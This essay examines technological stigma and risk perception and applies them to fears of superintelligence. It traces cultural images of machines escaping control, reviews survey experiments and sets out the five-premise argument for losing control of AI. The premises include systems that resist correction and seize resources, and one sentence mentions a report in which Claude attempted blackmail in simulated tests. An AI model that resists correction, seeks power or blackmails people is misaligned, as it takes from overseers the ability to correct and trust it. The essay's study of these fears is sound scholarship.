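# The stigma around artificial superintelligence and the fear that AI will escape control and supersede humanity

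## What it means for a technology to be stigmatized

Artificial superintelligence (superintelligence for short) is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. No such system exists yet. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Advanced AI, meaning the systems that companies build and sell today, can outdo specialists at particular tasks in mathematics or programming, but it meets neither definition because both require a large advantage over humans across a broad range of abilities.

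Many people, including a growing number of experts, fear that a superintelligence would escape human control and replace humanity. Social scientists use "stigma" to mean a mark that leads people to treat a person, place, product or technology as tainted and to shun it. Whether superintelligence carries such a mark is a separate question from whether it deserves one. The researchers who developed the concept studied much more ordinary things, such as apples, bottled water and landfill sites.

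In the spring of 1989, millions of Americans stopped buying apples after the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical growers used to regulate the fruit's growth, could cause cancer in children. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had prompted the report. The economist Howard Kunreuther and the psychologist Paul Slovic describe the case in their conference paper *Coping with Stigma* (1997). Wholesale apple prices fell by about a third between 1989 and 1990, revenues fell by more than $100 million, and many growers lost their farms, even though they had stopped using Alar soon after the broadcast. The evidence against Alar came from animal studies that used doses large enough to be acutely toxic in themselves, and no study of human populations had shown that it caused cancer.

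A year later, Perrier withdrew all its bottled water worldwide under pressure from consumers, even though the US Food and Drug Administration judged the health risk to be nil. Dirty filters had let a minute amount of benzene, a known human carcinogen, into the water. The company put its short-term losses at $79 million, and in the following year it lost half its share of the American market for imported mineral water.

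The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), traces the word to the Greeks, who cut or burnt signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that others would know to avoid them. He uses it for a deeply discrediting attribute, one that reduces its bearer in other people's minds from a whole and usual person to a tainted one. Whether an attribute discredits someone depends on what others expect of a person in that position. Goffman observes that in some American jobs people without a college education hide the fact, while in others the few who have one hide that. He adds that people infer further faults from the first, as when they shout at a blind man as though he were deaf.

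Gregory, Flynn and Slovic applied the concept to technology in a 1995 article, *Technological Stigma*. Kunreuther and Slovic (1999) explain that the ancient mark signified danger to society, so the idea extends to technologies, places and products that people perceive as unduly dangerous. Goffman's point about expectations also applies. According to *Risk perceptions, stigma, and health policy*, the public shuns a stigmatized product partly because a positive condition or expectation has been overturned. A trace of benzene matters more in mineral water, which people buy for its purity, than in solvent. Technological stigma is therefore the stigma attached to a technology because people see it as abnormally dangerous or as crossing a moral boundary.

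### How a hazard becomes a mark

Many dangerous things never acquire a stigma. Kunreuther and Slovic attribute the difference to mental images. Through experience, people come to associate good or bad feelings with their images of a thing, and a bad feeling acts as an alarm that makes them avoid it. Slovic and other researchers tested this in connection with Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a repository for high-level nuclear waste. They asked people what images a city's name brought to mind, had them rate each image as good or bad, and added up the ratings. One respondent's images gave San Diego ("good beaches", "zoo") a total of 10 and Los Angeles ("smoggy", "dirty") a total of −9. In one study, these totals predicted where people took their holidays over the next eighteen months. When asked about a nuclear waste repository, people gave words like "death", "pollution" and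 "somewhere else".

It is harder to show that such images lead to economic damage. The waste store did not exist, so researchers used an old nuclear-weapons test site in Nevada as a substitute. The test site had added only a modest amount of nuclear imagery to people's associations with the state, though people who had such images liked Nevada much less as a place for a holiday. Kunreuther and Slovic call this evidence indirect. Metz, a critic, doubted that the stigma of a waste store would cause the region significant losses. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994) replied in *Stigma happens* that much of Metz's evidence consisted of errors and misreadings of the research, but they were defending their own field, and a prediction about a facility that nobody has built is difficult to settle.

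Stigma spreads by a kind of contagion. Anthropologists have found in many cultures the belief that things that have once touched continue to influence each other, and psychologists have found it among present-day Americans. People treat this contamination as all or nothing, as when a parent throws away a sweet that a child has dropped on the floor, though rinsing it would be enough. The public often doesn't consider dose as toxicologists do, for whom a small enough amount of even a very toxic substance may pose little risk. In one survey that Kunreuther and Slovic cite, 85 percent of respondents in New Jersey agreed that they would not drink water containing even a tiny amount of a cancer-producing substance.

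Stigma spreads from products and industries to places. A state survey found no statistical difference in deaths, cancer or liver disease between a neighbourhood near a landfill in the Los Angeles area and comparable neighbourhoods, but residents continued to believe that the landfill endangered their health, and this belief lowered the value of their homes. A mere hint can stigmatize a person. In an experiment on innuendo, readers of a sentence such as "Ginger is not using drugs" formed as poor an image of Ginger as readers of a direct accusation. Kunreuther and Slovic suspect that the same is true of products and technologies, and that a single expert who expresses a minority view of a danger may be enough to start a stigma.

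Pictures of the worst case help stigmatize a technology. When California considered a terminal for liquefied natural gas at Oxnard in the 1970s, an opposition group used maps showing how far a cloud of exploding vapour would reach in different winds. Every resident could find their house under the cloud on at least one map, and the maps gave no probabilities. Federal regulators put the chance of one scenario, with 130,000 dead, at 1 in 710 septendecillion (Kunreuther and Slovic's paper defines a septendecillion as a number with 55 zeros). The state legislature passed a new siting law that ruled Oxnard out. The residents had ignored probability, but anyone who distrusted the regulators' figure had some reason to, because no model of an industrial plant can support a figure that small.

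*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how such a reaction spreads through a society. In its metaphor, borrowed from communications theory, an accident or a report of a danger sends out signals that "stations" receive: the scientists who assess the risk, the agency in charge, the news media, activist groups, local opinion leaders, friends and neighbours. At each station people filter the information, interpret it, attach values to it and pass on a stronger or weaker version. The public's reactions then have consequences of their own, including lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and lasting stigma. By their account, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, yet it devastated the company that owned the plant, cut the operation of reactors worldwide and may have raised concern about technologies as remote as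 genetic engineering. Signals can also fade, and Kasperson and colleagues give smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as hazards that the public takes too calmly. They do not treat amplification as distortion of a "true" risk, since public alarm sometimes corrects a technical assessment that counted only deaths. They offered the idea as a framework for research and left open whether it would ever predict which hazards set off an uproar.

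Economists can measure the effect of stigma on a product's price. Suppose a riskless version of the product would sell for B, and the real one has a probability p of causing its user an injury that costs L. A buyer who weighs the risk at its expected value will pay S = B − pL. If the market price drops to a lower value V, Kunreuther and Slovic count the difference, S − V, as the stigma. In a hypothetical case where B is $100, p is 1 in 100 and L is $500, the risk justifies a price of $95. If the product sells for only $60, stigma accounts for the other $35. The measure works only if the probability is known and buyers are neutral about risk, since a cautious buyer would pay less than $95 even without stigma.

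### Dread and unfamiliarity

Researchers who study risk perception try to explain why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. Risk perception is how dangerous people judge something to be, as distinct from its measured or modelled harm. The model for later work is an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies that included nuclear power, handguns, bicycles and food colouring.

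The participants first judged either the risk or the benefit of each item. They gave the lowest item on their list a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item with a 20 was twice as risky or beneficial as one with a 10. Next they decided whether each item's risk was acceptable as it stood and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be or how many times riskier it could acceptably be. Finally they rated every item on nine seven-point scales, covering whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the danger, how well scientists understand it, whether personal skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

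Average ratings on many of the nine scales rise and fall together across the 30 items. Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine scales with a few weighted sums, called factors. The first factor captures as much of the variation among the items as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of the rest. In 1978 the first factor accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the second for 21 percent. Researchers came to call them unknown risk and dread risk. A hazard scores high on unknown risk if it is new, slow to show its effects, and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed to it. It scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. These labels don't fit the first results neatly, because the ratings for dread and for mass death were about as closely tied to the unknown factor as to the dread factor.

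People wanted action on the things they feared. In the 1978 study, half of the individual judgements were that the item should be safer, and the riskier an item seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced (the correlations were 0.66 among those who had judged risks and 0.75 among those who had judged benefits). Participants had read in the instructions that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation, so their answers come close to measuring how much regulation they wanted. Fischhoff and colleagues could also predict the level of risk that people would accept from the two factors and perceived benefit.

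Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through an online labour market and kept the answers of the 75 who had evidently read the instructions. People's ranking of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83). The analysis produced the same two factors, dread and the unknown. Dread explained more of the variation than it had in the original study (37 percent, compared with 47 percent for the unknown factor) and now included the scales for involuntary and uncontrollable risk. Nuclear power was still dreaded but had fallen to tenth place on the unknown factor.

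The link between fear and the wish for restrictions was absent in 2013. Perceived risk no longer correlated significantly with how much safer people wanted a thing to be, and only about a quarter of the judgements asked for more safety. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, at 77 points, but the average participant found that level roughly acceptable. Motor vehicles had 50 points, and people who had judged the risks wanted them nearly eight times safer. The two factors explained 60 percent of the variation in perceived risk but only 21 percent of the variation in acceptable risk. Unexpectedly, items higher on the unknown factor received somewhat lower risk scores.

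Both samples were small, and they differed. The League members were a liberal, environmentally minded group in Oregon, while the online sample came from all over the country. Fox-Glassman and Weber also point out that many of the hazards had become safer and more familiar in the meantime, which may be why people demanded less. The replication therefore does not refute the older result, but it does mean that a high dread score is not enough to infer that people want something restricted. The list of hazards dates from the 1970s and does not include computers or AI. Still, superintelligence as its critics describe it is new, imposed on everyone, beyond control and potentially fatal to all, so it would presumably score near the top for dread whether or not that description is accurate.

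### Stigma and its neighbours

Handguns also show that people can consider something very dangerous without stigmatizing it. They may still tolerate, own or enjoy it. When people stigmatize something, they also see it as tainted and want to keep their distance even if the measurable risk is zero, as with Perrier.

People can object to a technology on moral grounds without thinking it dangerous. *Repugnant innovation* defines repugnant goods as those that many individuals do not want to buy or sell and do not want anyone else to buy or sell either. The standard example is a market in kidneys, which someone can oppose while accepting that the surgery is safe. Moral objection can become technological stigma when the breach of a moral boundary affects how people see everything associated with the technology, but a person who opposes one use on principle and accepts the others has not stigmatized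 the technology.

A taboo is a rule that forbids an act, and sometimes even discussion of it. People who keep a taboo seldom ask how much harm breaking it would do. Stigma is a judgement about a thing, and it can exist even where everyone is free to buy and discuss that thing. A moral panic is an episode of public alarm that is out of proportion to the threat and directed at a group or thing cast as an enemy of society. Some critics call the fear of AI a moral panic, which presupposes that the fear is exaggerated, while describing AI as stigmatized leaves open how large the danger is.

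Four tests follow from the cases above:

1. Do people reject the whole category, regardless of differences among its members? Shoppers in 1989 turned away from apples and apple products in general.
2. Does the taint spread by association, to things that share a name, a maker or a location with the hazard?
3. Do people avoid the thing at a cost to themselves? Many American cities contain once-developed land that buyers will not take at any price, because it might be contaminated, even where technical analyses put its likely benefits above the expected cost of a clean-up.
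4. Does the judgement resist evidence? Kunreuther and Slovic compare stigma with phobias, on which statistics have virtually no effect.

None of the four tests is conclusive alone, and all four are harder to apply to superintelligence. Someone who has worked through an argument that no superintelligence could be controlled will reject the whole category because of that argument, not because of taint. Nobody can boycott a product that does not exist, so the losses people accept to avoid it show up only indirectly, such as when they refuse useful present-day tools or want research stopped. The fourth test requires evidence that should change people's minds, and superintelligence has no safety record. Distrust complicates this test even for ordinary hazards, because residents who disbelieve an agency's health survey may be holding on to a stigma, or they may have caught the agency in a falsehood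 before.

A technology could pass all four tests and still deserve its reputation, so showing that it is stigmatized does not show that the fear of it is mistaken. Kunreuther and Slovic describe the branding of criminals in ancient Greece as a form of risk management, and they think stigma can still serve that purpose. In their view, restaurants and food manufacturers with lax safeguards against bacteria deserve stigma, and the prospect of losing business may deter others from being lax. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory likewise saw the stigma of nuclear waste as a symptom of fundamental problems in how the authorities chose sites.

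It can take years to learn whether a stigma was justified, as the case of British beef shows. Press reports in the autumn of 1995 linked beef to a fatal human brain disease, and by Christmas consumption in the United Kingdom had fallen by 20 percent and about 1.4 million households had stopped buying it. The authorities later destroyed hundreds of thousands of cattle. In 1999 Kunreuther and Slovic still could not say whether this had been a public health miracle or a wildly exaggerated response. Scientists have since accepted that people caught the disease from infected cattle, so the households that gave up beef were right about the cause. But deaths have stayed far below the worst forecasts of the time, and the risk to those households was small, as far as anyone can tell.

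### The stigma on the technology and the stigma on the fearful

Two stigmas come up in disputes about superintelligence. One falls on the technology and on the people and companies that want to build it. The other falls on people who say they are afraid of it. The usual dismissive label for them has become "doomer", meaning someone who thinks AI may well destroy or disempower humanity.

The second is stigma in Goffman's original sense because it attaches to people. Goffman lists "treacherous and rigid beliefs" and radical political behaviour among the blemishes of character that discredit a person. He also separates the discredited, whose mark everyone can see, from the discreditable, who can still hide it. A researcher who has signed a public warning about AI is in the first group, while one who shares the worry but keeps quiet about it at work is in the second and has to manage what colleagues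 find out.

Stigma around superintelligence makes the technology awkward to defend, while stigma around people who fear it makes that fear awkward to voice. The two work against each other, but both can be present in the same country or company, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Where being called a "doomer" can hurt someone's career, interviews and surveys that people answer under their own names may understate how many of them fear the technology. Where the technology is stigmatized, people who aren't particularly alarmed may say they are because those around them do.

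## How AI is pictured as a creation that escapes its makers

According to research on stigma, people avoid a thing because of the images it brings to mind. Images of machines that outgrow human control are older than computers, and most of those in use today go back to four texts dating from 1818 to 1960. Each text explains differently why the creation escapes, and readers tend to adopt the explanation along with the image.

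### Four old pictures

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein builds a living being out of dead matter, finds it hideous and runs away the night it wakes. The creature learns to speak and read, but the people it approaches beat it or flee. It kills Victor's young brother and demands a companion. Victor starts to build one but destroys it, fearing that the pair would have descendants who would endanger humans. In revenge, the creature kills his best friend and his bride. In long speeches, the creature blames its cruelty on how people treated it, so the novel is at least as much about a maker who deserts his creation as about one who goes too far. Popular retellings have mostly kept the overreaching scientist and the violent monster. People who know only these retellings assume that a made mind will be hostile however its maker behaves. The image was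 later applied to other technologies, as in "Frankenfood" for genetically modified food.

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". He described machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves far faster than animals because humans do the breeding. He wrote that machines would eventually stand to humans as humans stand to horses and dogs, and would probably treat humans well because they would still need people to feed and repair them. The letter, which involves no revolt, is an early picture of supersession, in which machines replace humans in work, in decisions or as the dominant kind of being, with or without a rebellion. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, but it is hard to tell how serious he was,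 since two years later he argued in the same newspaper that machines are extra limbs of the human body. His picture of supersession depends on the assumption that a more capable kind of being naturally takes over from a less capable one.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), taking it from *robota*, forced labour. In the play, a factory makes robot workers from artificial living matter and ships them worldwide. Humans stop working and then stop having children, while governments arm the robots as soldiers. A scientist at the factory alters some robots so that they can feel, and these lead a revolt that kills every human except one builder, whom the robots spare because he works with his hands as they do. The robots come to resent serving only after this deliberate change, though Čapek's audience assumes that any servant able to do everything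 will. Later robot stories often leave the change out.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), pictured a machine that escapes control without resenting its makers. His article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960) recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know the spell that stops it. Wiener thought people would be in the same position with any machine that works too fast for them to step in, so they would have to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it was what they really wanted. In his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he used a grimmer story, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Wiener's picture assumes that the machine does exactly what people ask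 and that people cannot state everything they want. Of the four pictures, it is the closest to the reasoning of present-day researchers who expect a loss of control, meaning a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their wishes.

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories about robots that destroy their makers. He called the reflex behind such stories the "Frankenstein complex", a term a character uses in his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947). In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), Asimov objected that people already build protection into dangerous things, such as hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. Engineers would do the same with robots, and his own robots obey three built-in laws, the first of which forbids harming a human. His objection holds only if someone can write laws that work, and in his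 plots the laws usually misfire. In "Little Lost Robot" the engineers have weakened the first law, and when an angry worker tells a robot to get lost, it obeys by hiding among dozens of identical robots. Wiener described the same danger in his article thirteen years later.

### How experts frame the danger

Framing means presenting a subject so that certain causes, dangers and remedies stand out. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes a common frame in science reporting that presents a technology as out of control and heading for disaster. Researchers call this frame "Pandora's box", "runaway science" or "Frankenstein's monster". Experts who warn about AI seldom mention Frankenstein and more often use three other frames.

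In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction, so people who disagreed about that could all sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests treaties, inspections and emergency planning. It also puts AI in the same class as dangers that have already killed people on a vast scale, although nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe of that kind. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba complains in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that scholars of existential risk prefer contemplating AI to studying calamities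 with plenty of data.

Others describe AI as a new species. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that someone will design an AI that replicates itself, "a new form of life that will outperform humans". Butler pictured steam engines in a similar way. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, was largely hopeful when he told an audience in 2024 that AI is best understood as something like a new digital species. Among critics of the comparison, Grba sees no reason why software that optimizes for a fixed goal would form the aim of dominating anyone, and the *Quillette* article compares AI with dogs, which people have bred to serve them.

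The image of a race towards a cliff is about the people building AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used it to describe the competition to build human-level AI. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, likewise described an out-of-control race between laboratories and asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The danger in this picture doesn't depend on a machine having desires of its own. Each competitor keeps going because the others do, even though all of them may know about the danger.

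| Frame | Cause | Who is to blame | Remedy | What people overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein's monster | A scientist's ambition | The lone inventor | Leave some things unmade | Companies, customers and regulators, and the maker's duty of care |
| Next stage of evolution | Steady improvement of machines | Nobody in particular | Stop all development, or give way | People choose what to build |
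| Workers who revolt | Exploitation | The owners | Treat the workers better, or make none | A system can do harm without a grievance |
| Wish granted too literally | A badly stated goal | The designer | State goals better and keep a way to stop | Deliberate misuse, and who chooses the goal |
| Pandemics and nuclear war | Left open | Left open | International agreements | The profit in selling AI, and its present harms |
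| New species | Superior intelligence | The machine | Containment or coexistence | The machine's dependence on owners, chips and electricity |
| Race towards a cliff | Competition | Rival companies and governments | A joint halt | Doubt about where the edge is, and the benefits of going further |

The frames suggest different remedies, so two people who both say they fear that AI will escape control may want opposite things. Someone who thinks of *R.U.R.* may worry that engineers will mistreat a machine with feelings, while someone who thinks of the sorcerer's apprentice wants a reliable way to switch it off. The frames also affect where a stigma would fall. People who talk about evolution or a new species blame no company or official, so any stigma falls on the technology itself, while the race frame places it on the competitors.

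### An experiment on humanlike language

Ordinary descriptions of AI may also make it seem like a creature with a will of its own. Journalists and companies write that a system "thinks" or "decides", and critics say this wording makes people overestimate what AI can do and adds to fears about lost jobs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this wording changes people's opinions.

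Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through the online platform Prolific. They kept 815 of 900 responses, all from people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about what they had read. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven to eight pages of excerpts from published articles, and answered questions again. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five texts. Two were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, which pick products or films for users. Each topic had a humanlike version and a plain version with the same content. For the plain version, the researchers changed verbs that suggest a mind and rewrote sentences in which AI acts by itself so that people use it as a tool. For example, the claim that nobody understands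 how the models "think and make the decisions they do" became the claim that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

A fifth group of 97 people read unedited warnings from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper story about Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulated tests in which its model Claude attempted blackmail.

The table gives the average change in each group's answers. The replacement measure is the share of answers to six questions that favoured AI over human doctors, teachers, experts or company. The other measures use five-point scales.

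| Change after reading | Chatbot text, humanlike | Chatbot text, plain | Recommendation text, humanlike | Recommendation text, plain | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| AI will or should replace humans | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
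| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

Agreement about loss of control fell in every group because the questions differed before and after reading. People first judged mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI, and later judged starker ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Only the differences between groups are therefore informative. The groups that read the two chatbot texts differed by 0.12 points, and those that read the two recommendation texts differed by 0.06 points in the opposite direction. Both differences are below the half point that Hou and colleagues had set as a small but meaningful effect.

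They judged the results by Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With both topics combined, the data on loss of control were about 7 times more probable if humanlike wording has no effect than if it does, and the data on replacement were about 9 times more probable. The researchers count anything above 3 as moderate evidence and anything above 10 as strong. Twelve of their thirteen measures favoured no effect, and the other, on whether AI will teach as well as human teachers, was inconclusive. For the chatbot texts alone, the factor for loss of control was only 1.9, which is inconclusive.

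After reading the warnings, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, with strong evidence for both changes. Their result on loss of control was inconclusive, though their agreement fell less than any other group's. The paper does not test that difference between groups, which is the most relevant one here. The share of these readers who expected AI to replace human experts rose by about 9 percentage points, but the evidence was again inconclusive. They also seemed to describe a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. The paper describes the evidence for this as strong, but the reported Bayes factor of 2.67 is in the range it treats elsewhere as inconclusive.

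Participants read for less than an hour, and the texts on chatbots and recommendation systems were neutral explanations that did not describe AI rebelling against its makers. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that verbs like "think" alone produce fear. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of such language could still have an effect.

### Do films cause the fear?

People often attribute the fear of AI to films. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, begin with the film *I, Robot* (2004) and write that such stories have fuelled "mass hysteria". As evidence, they cite the almost 34,000 people who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. That number doesn't show why anyone signed, and the letter gave its own reasons.

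Bingaman and colleagues tested the claim in March 2020 with a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Participants read a definition of AI with an added sentence on its benefits, one on its dangers (including that it "could spell the end of humanity"), both, or neither. Some also saw pictures of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, of friendly-looking robots, or of two film villains, Skynet (the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films) and Ultron (a robot from the *Avengers* series). Participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4. People who read about dangers scored 2.41 and people who read about benefits 2.59, a small difference, and neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among those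 who saw Skynet and Ultron with the sentence on dangers, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the sentence on benefits.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found something similar for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In an article for Good Authority, they describe a survey of 1,000 Americans. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition, nor did first asking people which robot films they had seen. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. Few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their view.

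People who watch science fiction, by contrast, tend to be more favourable towards AI in general. The University of Delaware reports that in the same March 2020 survey, 67 percent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55 percent of people who never watch it. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports a preliminary finding that visitors to a London film event who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, found that science fiction viewers were more in favour of uploading human minds to computers. People who like technology probably choose to watch such films, so these findings are weak evidence of how the films affect viewers' attitudes.

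*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) addresses part of this problem by following up with 1,205 of the March 2020 participants about six months later. In the first round, the researchers had asked what the words "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind. Eleven percent named a work of science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, and 13 percent mentioned a danger. Only 56 people, about 3 percent, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a film, but no more likely to mention a danger, and people who named a film supported AI as much as others did. Viewing predicted whether someone's support rose or fell over the six months only in combination with other habits. Heavier viewing was associated with a less favourable change among people who often talked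 about technology with friends and family, but with a more favourable one among those who followed technology news. Together, these combinations explained less than 1 percent of the variation in later attitudes.

This is roughly what one would expect if films give people words for a fear that has other causes. If films caused the fear, heavy viewers should become more afraid over time, and people randomly assigned to watch a frightening film should still be more afraid months later. Nobody seems to have run such a randomized test with a film about a menacing AI. In the closest experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction* by Appel, Krause and colleagues, 56 students watched either *Robot and Frank*, about an old thief who befriends his service robot, or a film without robots. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of humanlike robots, which was associated with a stronger sense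 of connection to them and more willingness to use one. The pattern held two weeks later. A whole film can thus affect attitudes where a still picture does not, although the group was small and the robot was friendly.

A better test would also have people describe exactly what they expect to go wrong. Someone whose fear came from *The Terminator* should describe a hostile machine with an army, while someone whose fear came from researchers is more likely to describe a system that pursues a badly chosen goal. The 2020 questions recorded only first associations. *From tools to thieves* (2025) argues that people's metaphors for AI can reveal perceptions they find hard to put into words. But the metaphor a person chooses doesn't show where the feeling behind it came from.

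Researchers also lack a comparison group, because almost every American adult already knows about killer robots. An experiment can measure the effect of one more exposure but can't remove the earlier ones. Comparing periods helps a little. A guest on Marketplace's *Why AI is Hollywood's favorite monster* (2024) pointed out that Americans were more optimistic about AI in the mid-1980s than in recent polls, even though *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), with its murderous computer, and the first *Terminator* (1984) had already been in cinemas. People became more doubtful as AI became real. Comparing cultures would help too. The *Quillette* article attributes the fear to an evolved distrust of strangers' minds, which also makes people imagine hostile aliens and ghosts. If that is right, people who have never seen a robot film should also be wary of AI, and the films would be a result of the distrust.

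Fiction could also influence the public indirectly, through experts. Grba points out that science fiction has inspired generations of engineers, and that Vernor Vinge, who helped popularize the idea of runaway machine intelligence, was both a computer scientist and a novelist. If stories shaped the experts' warnings and the warnings then persuaded the public, an experiment with pictures of Skynet would not detect this influence. In the 2026 experiment, it was expert warnings that changed people's opinions. Even if an expert first met an idea in a novel, whether it is correct depends on the argument for it.

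## The argument that superintelligence could not be controlled

Experts who fear a loss of control mostly rely on some version of an argument with five premises:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than humans.
2. Such systems will pursue goals.
3. Their builders cannot reliably set those goals.
4. Most goals give a system a reason to gain resources and to resist correction.
5. In a conflict with humans, the more capable system would prevail.

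If all five premises are true, and someone builds and uses such a system, humans will permanently lose control of it. None of the premises requires the system to hate people or be conscious. Machines might also replace people without any conflict, but that is a different argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, hold the strong version of this argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They want governments to prevent this by treaty. Others think the premises are only likely, or only possible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns a probability to each step of a more cautious version. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds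 research on such risks.

### More capable than humans

In his 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, Good also gave a reason to expect progress to speed up. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design a better machine than they can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

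Whether progress would explode depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose it takes twelve months to double a system's ability, and a system with twice the ability does research twice as fast. If the next doubling requires the same amount of work, it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the endless series adds up to two years. If each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, the extra speed cancels the extra work and every doubling takes a year. If the work quadruples each time, progress slows. Nobody knows which case applies to AI, and a shortage of chips or electricity could hold back even a system that thinks very fast.

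The first premise does not require an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith relies less on one than earlier writers did. He starts from the limits of the human brain, which has to fit in a skull, runs on about 20 watts and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers have none of these limits, so he thinks it very likely that artificial systems could learn and reason much better than people do.

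Some critics reply that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nothing can simply be smarter than a human. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's standard humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees' survival depends on what humans decide.

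The same dispute opened a long exchange in the autumn of 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined and set out his arguments in an open letter in *Quillette*. In his view, people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

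In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his argument requires only common sense. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but knows of no compelling reason for it to do so just below human level. Psychologists have found that mental abilities tend to be correlated in humans, other primates and rats. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training. He also points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop failing at sums such as two trophies plus one, and that the next generation solved them easily.

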